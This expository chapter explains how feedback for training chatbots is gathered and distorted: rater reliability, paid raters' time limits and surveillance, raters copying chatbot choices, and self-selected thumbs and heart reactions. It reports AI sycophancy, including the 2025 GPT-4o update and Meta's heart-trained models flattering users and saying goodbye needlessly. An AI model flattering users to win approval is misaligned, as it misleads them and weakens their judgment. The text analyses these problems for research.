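Experts can agree closely on some qualities of an answer but less closely on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support answers. Their agreement was 0.80 on how much an answer soothed the user but 0.40 on how much it endorsed the user. The second figure is very uncertain because the sample was so small.

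Hiring more experts makes the average rating more stable. If r is the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of an average of k raters is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When a single rater's reliability r is 0.27, as among the psychiatrists, averaging the scores of three raters raises reliability to about 0.53, and averaging nine raises it to about 0.77. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern for simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. Individual experts had a reliability of 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five measures, while the estimates for averaged ratings were 0.79 to 0.84.

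A stable average can still be a poor standard. If one psychiatrist gives an answer 4 because she considers the reminder unnecessary and another gives it 2 because he considers it essential, the average of 3 represents neither view. The average also depends on how many psychiatrists with each view the developer happened to hire. The label "rated by psychiatrists" can hide this slant because it suggests that they all apply the same standard.

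A developer that asks psychiatrists whether an answer misstates a drug's side effects is paying for knowledge that most people lack, and one psychiatrist can show that another is wrong. Clinical expertise also helps in deciding whether a chatbot should keep reminding a lonely user that it is a machine, because clinicians can study whether the reminders help or harm people. But the decision depends partly on how to weigh comfort against candour, and psychiatrists' training does not automatically give them more authority on that than the people who use the chatbot.

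## Reports from paid raters: time limits, insecure work and use of AI tools

The psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbots had 90 minutes to discuss the standard before they started. By contrast, people who rate answers for AI companies often work for a subcontractor, get five minutes per task and never learn which model they are training. Most public information about their work comes from journalists, interviews and surveys, including a survey by a union trying to organise them.

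### A survey of American data workers

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States from April to July 2025, and interviews with 15 of them. AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, a branch of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. The respondents worked for 28 companies, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Some rated chatbot answers, while others compared search results, moderated content or wrote text.

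The raters earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. But 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% waited for more than eight hours, and only 30% earned anything for that time. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week averages $11.76 an hour. More than half received no pay for the tests that qualified them for work.

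Only 14% of respondents said their employers' standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and 36% called them very unclear. Almost a third had been suspended, nearly always without pay. In Ho and colleagues' study, uncertainty about rejection made proofreaders more careful, but raters judging matters of taste can only guess what the reviewer likes.

The survey can't show how common these conditions are. The researchers tested their questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to see it and reply. Some of the figures rest on very few people. For example, 16 of the 22 people who had worked out their real hourly pay (73%) believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point. The interviews are better evidence that particular practices exist, especially when workers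 at different companies describe the same one.

WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European team that recruited differently, by offering a short questionnaire as a task on several work platforms. More than 5,000 people completed it. This method reaches workers with no connection to a union, but misses those who have already quit. Many respondents were highly educated people who had trouble getting other jobs, such as migrants and people caring for relatives. In the American survey, 34% reported a disability, and respondents valued being able to work from home at hours they chose. People with few alternatives have more to lose from a suspension, so they have more reason to give whatever answer seems safe.

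### Five minutes to read an essay

About 69% of the American respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A third reported skipping tasks or passing them to someone else every week because of the limits. If people mostly skip the long and difficult tasks, the finished data will contain too many easy ones, even if raters carefully label every task they complete.

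Google's contracted raters have complained about time limits for years. In 2023, they sometimes had as little as three minutes to judge an answer from Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In the 2025 survey, a woman working on Google projects through GlobalLogic said she checked facts all day with five minutes per task. Another worker recalled a manager pressing staff to work faster, telling them, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". The tasks differ too much to show whether the limits have tightened overall.

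*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic paid general raters from $16 an hour and "super raters", who usually had advanced degrees, $20 or more. The company laid off hundreds of people in early 2025, some of whom found out when their logins stopped working on a Monday morning. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, was responsible for working conditions.

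A time limit can also turn hourly pay into pay per task. One Telus worker had to check YouTube videos for rule violations. A video might last three hours, but the limit was five minutes, and he said he would get five minutes' pay even if he took ten. At $14 an hour, that is $1.17 per video, or $7 an hour for a worker who spends ten minutes on each. On Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, a former worker described tasks that expired after an hour and paid nothing if unfinished.

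Time limits probably slant ratings as well as making them noisier. In a few minutes a rater can see whether an answer is fluent, well organised and long, but may not have time to check whether it is true. One rater in the survey noticed that a model had recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, and said the claim was completely false. A rater short of time might have given the answer high marks for its tone.

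Google also made it harder for raters to decline tasks they didn't understand. Until late 2024, it encouraged them to pass specialised answers to someone with more knowledge. It then told them to rate the parts they understood, which in a medical answer are likely to be the least important parts.

Some Outlier workers had two hours to get a model to misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. Like the workers paid for each planet they marked, they had a reason to count doubtful cases. They also had a reason to reuse a trick that had worked before, even though the developer would learn little from it about the model's other weaknesses.

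Accuracy targets don't necessarily correct these problems. Fraizer reported that GlobalLogic expected content moderators to be 97% accurate while forbidding them to ask one another too many questions. That target might be reasonable for questions with clear answers, but where careful people often disagree, moderators can reach it only by learning to predict the reviewer's answers. A former Outlier worker complained that the projects "were subjective but they like to say it is objective".

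The union and TechEquity didn't compare hurried labels with unhurried ones, or examine any model trained on them. The planet-hunting experiment makes it plausible that paying people for speed causes them to miss things, but it can't show how much a five-minute limit changes a chatbot. To measure that, a company would have to collect labels on the same answers with and without the limit, train a model on each set and compare the two models.

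### What the company in the middle earns

An AI developer usually buys ratings from a data company, which pays the raters and keeps the difference. Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, a guide for customers, recommends paying raters by the hour, at least at first. It argues that paying by the task makes people rush, skim the instructions and pick the easiest items. It also says developers change their instructions so often that any price per task is soon out of date. But hourly pay gives raters little reason to work quickly.

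The data company's incentives depend on how it charges. Suppose a developer pays it $30 for each rated answer. If the company pays the rater $20, it keeps $10, and if it finds someone who will do the job for $12, it keeps $18. It therefore profits from hiring cheaper raters and checking their work less, as long as the developer doesn't notice. If it instead charges the rater's pay plus a 30% fee, it makes $6 on the $20 rater and only $3.60 on the $12 one, so it earns more by supplying more expensive raters.

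Mercor charges a percentage fee, which it acknowledges can tempt a company to recommend overqualified people. It also earns more when hourly work takes longer. The guide is sales material for the arrangement Mercor prefers, and it gives no data for its claim that hourly pay produces better ratings. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, workers paid by the minute marked planets most precisely, which offers some support for the claim.

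Mercor also describes ways to combine the two. A customer can pay by the hour but cap the paid time per task, though Mercor warns that a cap discourages people from taking on complex work. Raising pay for better work requires an objective measure of quality, and Mercor expects raters to dispute it.

### Experts at short notice

The high hourly rates for experts attract laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people with full-time jobs who want extra income, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). A lawyer with plenty of clients has less reason to apply, so the experts who train models may differ from the busiest people in their professions. Nobody has measured whether their judgments differ too.

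The pay can stop without warning. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, follows a writer he calls Katya, who had lost her content-marketing work to AI. Mercor hired her and required her to install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people writing questions that users might ask, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. Nobody told her whose model the work was for.

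Katya's project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Mercor soon offered her another project and, having just lost one, she accepted. The introductory meeting was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep.

For Katya's second job, Mercor paid her to judge whether a chatbot's tone was appropriate in its conversations with users. Many of the users seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English, and they might have judged the tone differently.

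Dzieza spoke to dozens of workers, and Longreads' summary of the feature quotes a screenwriter who called the work "the gig economy to the very extreme". Some earned decent money, but that took luck, speed and a high score on each platform's undisclosed measures of productivity. Such reporting shows why someone might take on more hours than they can work well, but it can't show what the typical contractor earns or how accurate the ratings are.

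Junior workers have similar trouble with unpaid time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British Outlier worker who did about 36 hours of work at $15 an hour in three months, plus 12 hours of unpaid training. Counting the training, he earned at most $11.25 an hour. Someone in his position loses money by studying the instructions longer than necessary.

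Reviewers don't always know more than the people they review. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down an answer. When workers appealed, managers often told them to raise their average by submitting more good work. An expert can then earn more by writing what the reviewer expects, which defeats the purpose of hiring an expert.

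### Training a replacement

In the union's survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Journalists now do this work too. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist who had worked for Meta compared AI to a car and people to its fuel.

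This gives professionals a motive to hold back their best work, but also a motive to do well. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) reports that many see training AI as perhaps the only way to stay relevant. The union and TechEquity recorded plenty of resentment but no case of anyone deliberately giving bad ratings. Workers who did so would have good reason not to mention it, but they would also risk losing the income.

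### What monitoring can catch

Data companies that pay by the hour need evidence that people are working. On October 27, 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. A French research group found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses its practices and workers agree to them. When Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) described the dispute in early November, no regulator had found wrongdoing.

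Activity tracking can show that a rater left the desk or pasted in a paragraph, but not whether they understood what they read. A rater who pauses to consider whether an argument is sound may look idle, while one who scrolls and clicks at random looks busy. If low activity leads to suspension, raters have a reason to spend less time thinking.

### Slant from the employer's instructions

Raters who are careful, well paid and honest can still produce slanted labels if their employer asks for them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, employs "AI tutors" to judge and improve the answers of its chatbot, Grok. According to a Business Insider investigation reported by CBS News, xAI instructed these tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". xAI also told them that Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and shouldn't claim that both sides of a debate have merit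 when they don't.

Suppose a conservative tutor and a liberal tutor read an answer about hiring discrimination that contains a phrase their instructions count as "woke". Both may mark the answer down to keep their jobs, and their agreement would look like evidence of quality. Marking it down would also help them pass a gold question written to the same instructions. Hiring tutors with more varied politics would change little.

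All rating instructions favour some values, including the instruction to InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first. xAI's were unusual in naming one political tendency as a problem to look for. A tutor who followed them conscientiously would examine left-leaning answers more closely than right-leaning ones, and so find more faults in them, even if both kinds had the same number.

Grok's answers changed in 2025, but probably not mainly because of the tutors. The New York Times asked successive versions 41 political questions. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData (2025). The Decoder attributes the rightward shift to changes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. One of these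 instructions was to "be politically incorrect".

A version of Grok for businesses, without those prompt instructions, gave more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompt mattered a great deal. The tutors' labels may also have had an effect, but there is no version of Grok trained without them to compare. The instructions to tutors are good evidence that an employer can ask for a slant, but we can't infer much from them about how much of it reached the model.

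### When the rater asks a chatbot

A rater can also save time by letting an AI model judge the answers. Suppose a comparison pays $1 and takes six minutes to read properly, which works out to $10 an hour. A rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice might finish in one minute and earn $60 an hour. Hourly pay removes most of that gain, but a chatbot still saves effort and helps a slow reader meet a time limit.

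Sometimes the employer suggests using AI tools. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater and union member, said in an interview that when raters didn't know something, managers told them to ask Gemini and finish in five minutes instead of spending an hour on their own research. The raters were working on Google's models. If Gemini wrote a false claim because it had learned something wrong, it may well confirm that claim when a rater asks.

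Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using AI. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who may have run more studies or become better at spotting it. Researchers who had seen workers use AI were probably more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

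That 44% is a share of researchers, not of workers. For workers, Velutharambath and colleagues cite two earlier figures. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that 34% of participants on Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions. The second figure could be too low, because people may be reluctant to admit to using AI. It also doesn't mean that a third of the answers came from AI, because someone who says yes may use it only occasionally. Both figures concern writing, and nobody has published a comparable one for preference labels.

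Detecting AI use is unreliable even for written answers. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 28 cited a typical AI style and 28 cited suspiciously fast work. Only five had used automated detectors, which do much worse when someone paraphrases the text. Blocking copy and paste makes AI use less convenient but doesn't stop it. Of the 44, 17 had rejected workers' submissions, and some of those workers may have been fluent writers who hadn't used AI. Six had kept the suspect answers in their data and treated them like the rest.

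A preference label shows even less about whether a rater used AI, because it is only a click. A rater who copies a chatbot's choice can wait a few minutes before submitting it so that the timing looks normal. The usual checks can even reward copying. In Hartmann's pronoun study, the best AI model was far more accurate than the crowdworkers, so a bonus for passing gold questions would go mostly to people who used the model. On questions with a right answer, the copied labels might well be better than the raters' own.

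For matters of taste, the copied labels add slant. Suppose 40% of people prefer answer A, but a popular chatbot chooses A 90% of the time. If a third of raters copy the chatbot, A receives:

(2/3 × 40%) + (1/3 × 90%) = 57% of the labels

A now wins even though most people prefer B, and it would win whenever more than a fifth of raters copied. The copied labels agree with one another because they come from the same model, so the data also looks more reliable. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research showing that AI-written text is less varied than human text and can suppress less common perspectives, but this may not apply to the choices a model makes when it labels data.

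Developers often choose to label data with AI models, and then they know which model produced each label. They don't know this when raters copy labels from an AI tool, and they may use that supposedly human data to check whether their AI labels match what people want. If both sets come from similar models, the labels will match even when people would disagree with them.

Researchers could estimate how much raters copy chatbots by randomly assigning them to work at home or in a supervised room without a chatbot, and giving both groups the same pairs of answers. If the home group's choices were closer to a popular model's, copying would be the likely reason. This would not show which raters had copied, since some honestly prefer the same answers as the chatbot.

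## Deployed chatbots: what thumbs-up and emoji reactions select for

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes have no reviewer to please, no time limit, and little reason to let another chatbot judge the answers for them, but they seldom use the feedback buttons.

### How few people respond

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined how developers at Google used Cider Chat, an AI assistant in the company's programming software. They randomly sampled 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests in nine weeks. These developers sent about 36,000 messages and used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button about 200 times, a rate of 0.6%. About 2% of their conversations contained a rating. The researchers think people lack the motivation to interrupt their work to rate responses.

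Heart reactions are rarer still. Users of the general-purpose chatbot Meta AI can press and hold an answer to attach a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they do this for about 0.1% of messages.

Users choose when to respond, and the answer they have just read can affect that choice, which can slant the feedback. A low response rate does not by itself cause a slant. Just 200 ratings from a random sample of answers would be enough to estimate a satisfaction rate of 80% to within about six percentage points.

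Whether users click the thumbs also depends on what they think the buttons are for. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose the thumbs in scenarios where the answer was unhelpful or irrelevant. When the answer was potentially harmful, some looked for a way to report it instead, especially if they assumed the thumbs only recorded a vote. Thumbs-down data may therefore miss some of the worst answers.

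A chatbot that looks popular when a company counts hearts could look unpopular when it counts written remarks. Nam and colleagues used an AI model to classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages, and found that about 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive. Developers often have to explain what went wrong to get a better answer, but they can carry on working without comment when they are satisfied. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that positive remarks were rare in two collections of chatbot conversations.

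### How honest ratings can favour flattery

Suppose a chatbot can comment on people's work in two styles, one that flatters them and one that corrects their mistakes. Each style satisfies 80% of users. Dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 1% of the time in both cases. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 2% of the time after flattery, because it puts them in a good mood, but only 1% of the time after a correction. If 10,000 people receive each style, the ratings look like this:

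| | Flattery | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 160 | 80 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 20 | 20 |
| Positive share of ratings | 89% | 80% |

Flattery scores higher than correction even though every rating is sincere and both styles satisfy the same number of people. Flattery would still tie if it satisfied only two-thirds of its users.

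The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down depends on two things:

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = (satisfied users / dissatisfied users) × (response rate of satisfied users / response rate of dissatisfied users)

The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down is 4 × 2 = 8 for flattery and 4 × 1 = 4 for correction. The slant arises because satisfied users are twice as likely as dissatisfied users to respond after flattery, but equally likely after correction. If they were twice as likely after both styles, both would score 89%.

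A developer who knew the response rates could correct for them. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) tests a more elaborate correction on simulated ratings. The plain average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. The corrected estimate came within 4 to 13 points when the method started with good information about how readily users leave each kind of rating, but missed by 22 to 33 points without it. To get that information, a company would have to find out what the silent users thought, for example by surveying a random sample of them.

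### Evidence from online reviews

The response rates in the flattery example are invented, but researchers have measured self-selection in online reviews. Ratings of products such as books and films tend to be extreme, with more five-star than one-star ratings and few in between. When Hu and colleagues (2009) required people to review a CD, their ratings were much less extreme than those on Amazon.

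*Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, by Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, examines Glassdoor, where employees rate their employers from one to five stars. New visitors who have looked at three reviews or salaries must contribute something before seeing more. The researchers compared reviews written in response to this rule with voluntary ones, using 188,623 reviews from 2013 to 2016. After they adjusted for differences between the reviewers, voluntary reviews were 4.3 percentage points more likely to give five stars and 1.4 points more likely to give one star.

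These gaps are small, but they changed some rankings. Consulting ranked higher than advertising and marketing among people who had faced the rule, but lower among volunteers.

Glassdoor did not assign people to the rule at random, and visitors who look up several employers may differ from people who arrive ready to post a review. An earlier company analysis, *Give to Get* (Chamberlain, 2017), also found that the rule reduced extreme ratings, but one-star reviews fell more than five-star ones (3.6 points against 2.1). It is therefore hard to predict whether volunteers will make an employer look better or worse.

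Marinescu and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment with 639 workers on Mechanical Turk, who earned 20 cents for a short survey about their main employer. Some had to write a review to be paid, and others could decline and still be paid. Without an extra incentive, 67% of those with a choice wrote a review. An extra 15 cents raised this to 84%, but an extra 5 cents made no difference. A reminder that reviews help other people raised it to about 82%, though that increase could be due to chance.

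Without an incentive, the voluntary reviews were more negative than the required ones. The journal version of *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews* also describes them as more extreme, although the difference in the spread of ratings fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.074). With the 15-cent bonus or the general reminder, voluntary and required reviews did not detectably differ, but with only about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

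The reminder also made the required reviews more negative, perhaps because people didn't want to mislead others by being too positive. An incentive can therefore change what people say as well as who responds. A chatbot company could copy Glassdoor by requiring randomly selected users to rate an answer before they continue, but some would click any rating to get past the question.

### Meta trains a chatbot on hearts

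Han and colleagues used heart reactions to train Meta AI. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A rise of ten percentage points in a person's rate of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

The researchers collected a million answers, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. They labelled an answer 1 if the user had given it a heart and 0 if not. Because hearts are rare, they added extra examples with hearts until these made up 10% of the data. They then trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart.

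This method scores a missing reaction as zero. In the flattery example, 1.6% of all users would give a heart to flattery and 0.8% would give one to a correction, so flattery would receive twice the reward even though both satisfied the same number of people. Counting only positive reactions makes the slant larger than counting both thumbs-up and thumbs-down did.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In all three, they weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, both scored by separate reward models trained on expert annotators' labels. They set the weight on P[Love] to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

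| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A rise of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The smaller rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, and one user can give many hearts.

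The researchers describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because only differences between scores count. Under the Bradley-Terry formula used to train the helpfulness model, the 0.25-point gap between the original version and the version with the most weight on hearts means that annotators would prefer the original's answer about 56% of the time. They would prefer it to the middle version's answer about 52% of the time. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both heart-trained versions, and the heavier weight did not make them worse.

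Answers changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

P[Love] also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, since users seldom react warmly when a chatbot turns them down. The researchers tried to filter these examples out, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to limit the damage. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports that prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Some users may have been thanking a model for doing something it should have refused.

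The heart-trained versions also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The heart may have been for the whole conversation, but the reward model's training data attached it to the last answer. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish, and it overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!" Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness.

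### Predicting hearts is not the same as helping users

Han and colleagues also tested whether P[Love] could predict how users would react to a new model. For ten models that Meta had not trained on hearts, they compared the average P[Love] score on 10,000 prompts with the change in heart reactions when users tried the model. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta can predict quite reliably, before releasing a model, whether it will get more hearts.

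Both sides of that comparison measure hearts, so it can't show whether users were better off. The researchers don't claim to measure true satisfaction, and they report that P[Love] poorly distinguished factual answers from non-factual ones. They recommend using it only alongside other checks, because it would otherwise give too much weight to a positive tone.

The link between heart reactions and continued use doesn't prove that the chatbot's answers helped users. People who already like the chatbot may be more likely to do both, and people may keep using it even if its answers don't help them.

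In another test, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired answers and kept only one answer from each pair, labelled good or bad, to imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate than one trained on pairs. This suggests developers can learn from ratings of single answers. But every answer in the test had a label, so the test did not reproduce the problem that users choose when to rate.

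### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The company said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of users and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that memory made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI did not say how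 much each change contributed, so the episode is limited evidence about what thumbs data does by itself.

Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the model, and they seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. They were a poor check on a model trained partly on thumbs ratings, because flattery that raised the reward in training would also improve the test results. OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.

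Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though their concerns were more about its tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI launched it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

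OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's personality block a launch even when user tests look good. It also planned to let interested users try some models early. Those testers would also be self-selected, so they might like the model more than other users.

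Meta has since described a more cautious use of reactions in the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main reward came from trained annotators, because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. The team experimented with hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user replied within ten minutes. It kept only thumbs-up and continued conversation, which it used to help select training examples. Selecting for continued conversation should discourage needless goodbyes, though it could also reward a character for keeping people talking.

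Feedback from annotators doesn't depend on which users choose to press a button, but Meta asked its annotators to rank answers by how engaging they were. Meta wanted people to use the characters more, and seven of the eight models in the live tests increased use. Annotators with those instructions might choose flattery for the same reason that users do.

### When everyone has to rate

The flattery example assumed that both styles satisfied the same number of people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people may prefer the sycophantic answer. Their three experiments had 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that sided with either that person or the community. In the third, participants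 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were also 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions, in the two experiments for which the researchers give percentages. Yet after a sycophantic reply, participants were 25% to 62% more convinced that they were right and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

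Participants in the first and third experiments of Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint were recruited through Prolific and paid $2.50 or $4 to complete a survey that included the ratings, so these results don't come from self-selection among people pressing buttons. A company that persuaded every user to rate every answer could therefore still end up rewarding flattery. Participants also didn't seem to notice the flattery, since they described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one.

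The experiments compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral answer. In the live chats, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to do the opposite, whatever the participant had done. Some of the critical chatbot's low ratings may therefore have been deserved, so the results don't show that people prefer flattery to a fair answer that points out both sides' mistakes. This is hard to test because, as the researchers found, people often take a neutral answer as approval.

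Real ratings show a similar tension. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, which could distort the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

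In separate data from users who had left feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. Some users later regretted sending messages the model had drafted for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me", but any thumbs-up they gave when the draft arrived would not reflect that regret.

The thumbs-up data have the selection problem that Cheng and colleagues avoided, because people who welcome being told what to do may also be more likely to press the button. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings could reflect a genuine wish to defer to the model. They also found that risky conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the model's users had changed or only the users who gave feedback.

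### What users know that raters don't

Users also have information that hired raters lack. A programmer who tries a suggested fix soon knows whether it works, and someone who asks for help with a message to their sister knows what she is like. A hired rater has to guess, as Katya did when she judged a chatbot's tone.

Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of everyday users. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, add that people now ask chatbots about so many subjects that annotators may not know enough to judge the answers. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI described thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

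This case is strongest when users can find out whether an answer worked before they rate it. Even then they can be mistaken: Nam and colleagues warn that a developer may be happy with code that contains a subtle error. With advice about a family quarrel, the result may not be clear for weeks. A company could ask a random sample of users a month later whether the advice had helped. If most of them replied, this would reduce both premature ratings and self-selection.

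Companies can also learn from feedback without using it as a reward. Nam and colleagues suggest using frustrated or delighted messages to find conversations that researchers should read. The researchers can then decide whether a mistake or an accurate answer upset the user.

### Finding the attentive users

Users who do respond may still click carelessly. Gold questions and repeated items are little help here, because a chatbot company doesn't choose what its users ask. Cai and Li propose a different check, based on side-by-side choices like those in ChatGPT. The company would take one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model more often, while careless users should choose each about equally often:

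P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here η is the user's attention rate, as in the earlier model of paid raters, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model about 37 times out of 50. A user who is attentive only 20% of the time chooses it about 27 times.

The company needs an independent estimate of μ, the rate at which a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, because a user who chooses it 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6 or attentive only 20% of the time if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts label a few dozen pairs. An algorithm then alternates between estimating how attentive each user is and how attention varies across the group, until the estimates stop changing.

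Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each. Attentive choices came from a reward model and careless ones from a coin flip. They then trained a language model on the choices of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. In four main tests, this model beat the original 64% to 73% of the time, while a model trained on everyone's choices beat it 58% to 67% of the time. The filter made no difference when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then chose alike.

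Real users can be attentive and still disagree with the majority. Someone who picks the weaker model's answer 35 times out of 50, perhaps because it is shorter, is clearly not choosing at random. But the formula doesn't allow for such a person, so the method would class them as inattentive and discard their choices. If the stronger model tends to write more, the method would also keep a user who always picks the longer answer without reading. If the stronger model flatters more, a liking for flattery would count as attention. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users and estimating a separate μ for each group, which could preserve unusual preferences if the company can find enough users who share them.

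## Training experiments: how differences between raters reach the model

A company that filters its users' ratings hopes to change the finished model. To find out whether differences between raters affect the model, researchers have to train one on the ratings and examine how it behaves.

### A chatbot that learned whom to manipulate

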